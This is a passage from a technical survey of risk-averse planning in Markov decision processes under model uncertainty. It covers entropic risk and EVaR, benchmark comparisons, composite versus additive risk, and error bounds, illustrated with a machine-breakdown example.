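A cost t years ahead counts γᵗ times, so the planner evaluates it with a risk level of ηγᵗ. With c(s, a) as this year's cost, the recursion is

V_t(s) = min over a of ρ_ηγᵗ( c(s, a) + γV_{t+1}(s′) ).

Suppose the machine's breakdown probability is known to be 0.18, the initial η is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The risk of a year's breakdown cost, in that year's money, is 26.95 at the start, 20.8 after ten years and 18.3 after thirty, close to the mean of 18. If a service contract covers all breakdowns for 22 a year, the planner buys it for the first seven years and then stops, although the machine hasn't changed. The plan is consistent only if the planner keeps lowering η each year. Someone who recalculates from year eight with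 η = 0.01 buys the contract again.

Hau and colleagues use the falling risk level to handle plans without an end date. Their algorithm switches to the risk-neutral policy after T years, and the resulting loss is at most a constant times γ²ᵀ. If yearly costs vary by up to 100, with the same η and γ, the constant is 1,250 and the loss after 50 years is at most 0.03. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) keeps the risk level constant by not discounting. The best policy is then the same every year, provided the process eventually ends.

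### Why redrawn models reduce to the average

Hau and colleagues assume redrawn models and prove that the entropic risk of a policy is then the same as under the posterior-mean transition probabilities. The reason is that the draws in different years are independent, so the probability of a sequence of states is

E[P₁(s₁ | s₀) P₂(s₂ | s₁) …] = E[P₁(s₁ | s₀)] E[P₂(s₂ | s₁)] ….

If the model is redrawn independently at each step, every sequence is as likely as under the average model, so the total cost has the same distribution and any functional of that distribution has the same value. If the model is constant, the same P appears in every factor, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages, which is why the two-year breakdown probabilities, 0.058 and 0.032, differ.

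The gap widens with the length of the plan. Over ten years without discounting, and with η = 0.01, the entropic risk of the machine's total cost is 269 if the grade is redrawn every year and 463 if it is constant. The first figure is exactly the entropic risk of a machine with a certified breakdown probability of 0.18. When the grade is redrawn, the spread of the posterior has no effect, so a planner with ten records and one with ten thousand choose the same policy if their posterior means agree. Redrawing therefore treats estimation error in the same way as the plug-in rule with the posterior mean as the estimate.

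Hau and colleagues use models that are redrawn at each step because they are easier to optimise, and present the results as a foundation for constant models. For plans without an end date, they write that the transition function is the same at every step. Taken literally, that would make the model constant, but their reduction needs independent draws with the same average. Under a constant model, the tower property still lets the planner compute the entropic risk of a given policy for each grade and combine the results, but it doesn't make it easy to find the best policy.

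### EVaR through a series of entropic problems

EVaR lacks the tower property, but it is by definition the lowest value over η of the entropic risk plus the term −(log s)/η. Hau and colleagues use this to find the policy with the lowest EVaR. The planner can minimise over policies and η in either order, so for each η on a grid, the planner finds the best entropic policy by working backwards and adds the term, then keeps the policy with the lowest total.

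The grid spaces the values of 1/η evenly, so the charge rises by a fixed amount δ from one point to the next. If the best η lies between two grid points, moving to the point with the lower η can't raise the entropic risk and adds at most δ to the charge, so the result is within δ of the optimum, provided the grid extends far enough. With s = 0.01, yearly costs that vary by up to 100, γ = 0.9 and δ = 10, this requires solving 76 entropic problems.

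A quicker downhill search could stop at a local minimum and choose the wrong action. In an example by Hau and colleagues, with s = 0.5, one action costs nothing and the other gains 1 with probability 0.98 and costs 2 otherwise. The lower of the two actions' totals is 0.016 at η = 1, 0.347 at η = 2 and 0.173 at η = 4, and it approaches zero as η grows. A search that starts at η = 1 would settle at a total of about 0.011 and choose the gamble, although the action that costs nothing has the lower EVaR.

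In a 2023 paper on recursions for static risk measures, Hau and colleagues show that Ni and Lai's method for EVaR, which divides the risk level between stages, gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. The grid avoids this problem because it uses the definition of EVaR as a minimum over η.

### Tests on three planning problems

Hau and colleagues compare RASR with seven other methods on three standard problems. In "river-swim", a small uncertainty about the model greatly affects the result. In "population", the uncertainty is large but has little effect, and "inventory" combines features of both. The table shows their results converted to costs, as EVaR over the worst 1 per cent, so lower is better.

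| Functional across models | Functional for outcomes | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaR (RASR) | EVaR | −50 | 7,020 | −294 |
| Entropic, η not lowered over time | Entropic | −50 | 8,291 | −290 |
| Entropic | Mean | −45 | 8,628 | −290 |
| CVaR (Lobo and colleagues) | Mean | −34 | 8,714 | −280 |
| VaR, one algorithm | Mean | −45 | 8,874 | −257 |
| VaR, another algorithm | Mean | −34 | 8,731 | −281 |
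| Mean (Derman and colleagues) | Mean | −7 | 7,259 | −287 |
| None, average model | CVaR | −23 | 7,238 | −290 |

RASR should win this comparison, because the methods are scored on its own objective and the tests redraw the model at every step, as it assumes. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the ranking. Plain averaging comes within 4 per cent of RASR on two of the problems but does badly on river-swim. Keeping η constant raises the figure for population by 18 per cent, which supports using a falling risk level. The methods that guard mainly against a wrong model do worst on population, because they prepare for one bad model throughout, while bad and good years partly cancel out when the model is redrawn. A test that kept the model fixed during each run would be fairer to these methods and closer to the situation of a planner with estimated probabilities.

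### Adding the two risks or composing them

Some methods measure the risk from random outcomes and the risk from an unknown model separately, then add them. The sum is exactly the total risk when risk is measured by variance, but no such rule holds for CVaR. For the machine's cost, the variance within a grade averages 1,220 and the variance between the grades' expected costs is 256, and their sum of 1,476 is the variance under the mixture.

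Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, propose composing the two risks instead, which gives the two-level objective. They define additive risk as the average over the posterior of each model's own risk, and prove that composite risk is never lower. With CVaR over the worst fifth, the machine's additive risk is 60 and its composite risk is 100, while the CVaR of the mixture is 90. The theorem doesn't cover the sum of the outcome risk and model risk that they also define. Outcome risk is the average of the models' risks minus the risk of the mixture, and model risk is the outer functional of the expected cost. For the machine these are −30 and 50, which add up to 20, not 60.

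They test the two formulas on random mixtures of 100 normal distributions, with means drawn from a standard normal distribution and variances that also differ. Over 100 runs, the additive formula always gives too low a CVaR, as it must, because the average of the models' CVaRs never exceeds the CVaR of the mixture. The composite formula comes closer, especially in the far tail, but in other cases it can miss by more. For example, with very many equally weighted models that all have a variance of 1, the true CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is 2.92, while the additive formula gives 2.06 and the composite one 4.13. A planner who wants the CVaR of the mixture can compute it from simulated outcomes. Composition makes more sense for someone who wants extra protection against a wrong model and is willing to choose the level of that protection separately.

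### How far a wrong posterior can mislead

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a two-level objective at every stage and illustrate the inner level with a stock problem whose demand probabilities are known. A manager who minimises the average cost restocks to 8 units whenever 2 or fewer are left. With an inner CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, the manager still restocks to 8 but does so when 4 or fewer are left, or 5 or fewer if the CVaR covers the worst fifth. A method that takes the worst case over a relative-entropy ball around the model lowers the restocking target to 7. Aversion to bad luck and distrust of the model can thus change different parts of a policy.

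Han and colleagues also bound the error from planning with a posterior instead of the true transition probabilities q. For any policy, the two values differ by at most

(B/(1 − γ)) × max over s, a of ρ_out( Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − q(s′ | s, a)| ),

where ρ_out is the outer functional, p is a draw from the posterior and the sum runs over next states s′. If C is the largest cost in one period, B is C/(1 − γ) when the inner functional is the mean and 2C/(s(1 − γ)) when it is CVaR over the worst share s. The policy chosen with the posterior is worse than the best one by at most twice the bound.

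For a machine with yearly costs between 0 and 100 and γ = 0.9, the discounted total can't exceed 1,000. The bound is below that limit only when the error in the breakdown probability, as measured by the outer functional, is under 5 percentage points. With an inner CVaR over the worst fifth, the error has to be under half a percentage point. The bound also depends on a maximum over states and actions, which is a problem when the records are fixed. If no patient in the records received a certain treatment, the bound stays large however many other patients there are.

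Han and colleagues deal with this by letting the decision-maker keep collecting data and sometimes act at random, so that the posterior converges to the truth. They also calculate how many observations are enough. In a problem with 11 states, 3 actions, costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost can't exceed 10. With an inner CVaR over the worst half and an outer CVaR over the worst 60 per cent, coming within 1 of the best value is guaranteed only after more than 5 billion observations, even if every action is equally common in every state. The number required for the guarantee grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is far too pessimistic to use as an estimate of how many files a hospital needs.

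### When the costs are uncertain instead

Sometimes the planner knows how actions change the state but not how bad each state is. A hospital may know how often a treatment causes nausea but not how much patients mind it. The expected cost of a policy is then Σ u(s, a) c(s, a), where u counts how often the policy takes action a in state s. This is linear in the unknown costs c, so a planner who minimises the average needs only their posterior mean. Minimising outer CVaR becomes a linear programme, which is easy to solve, provided the policy may randomise. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses this approach when the posterior over rewards comes from watching an expert, and balances the mean against CVaR. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to larger problems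 by improving the policy in small steps instead of solving a linear programme. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) lets both costs and transition probabilities be uncertain and applies its method to disaster relief. When transition probabilities are uncertain, u also depends on the unknown model, and the problem is no longer linear.
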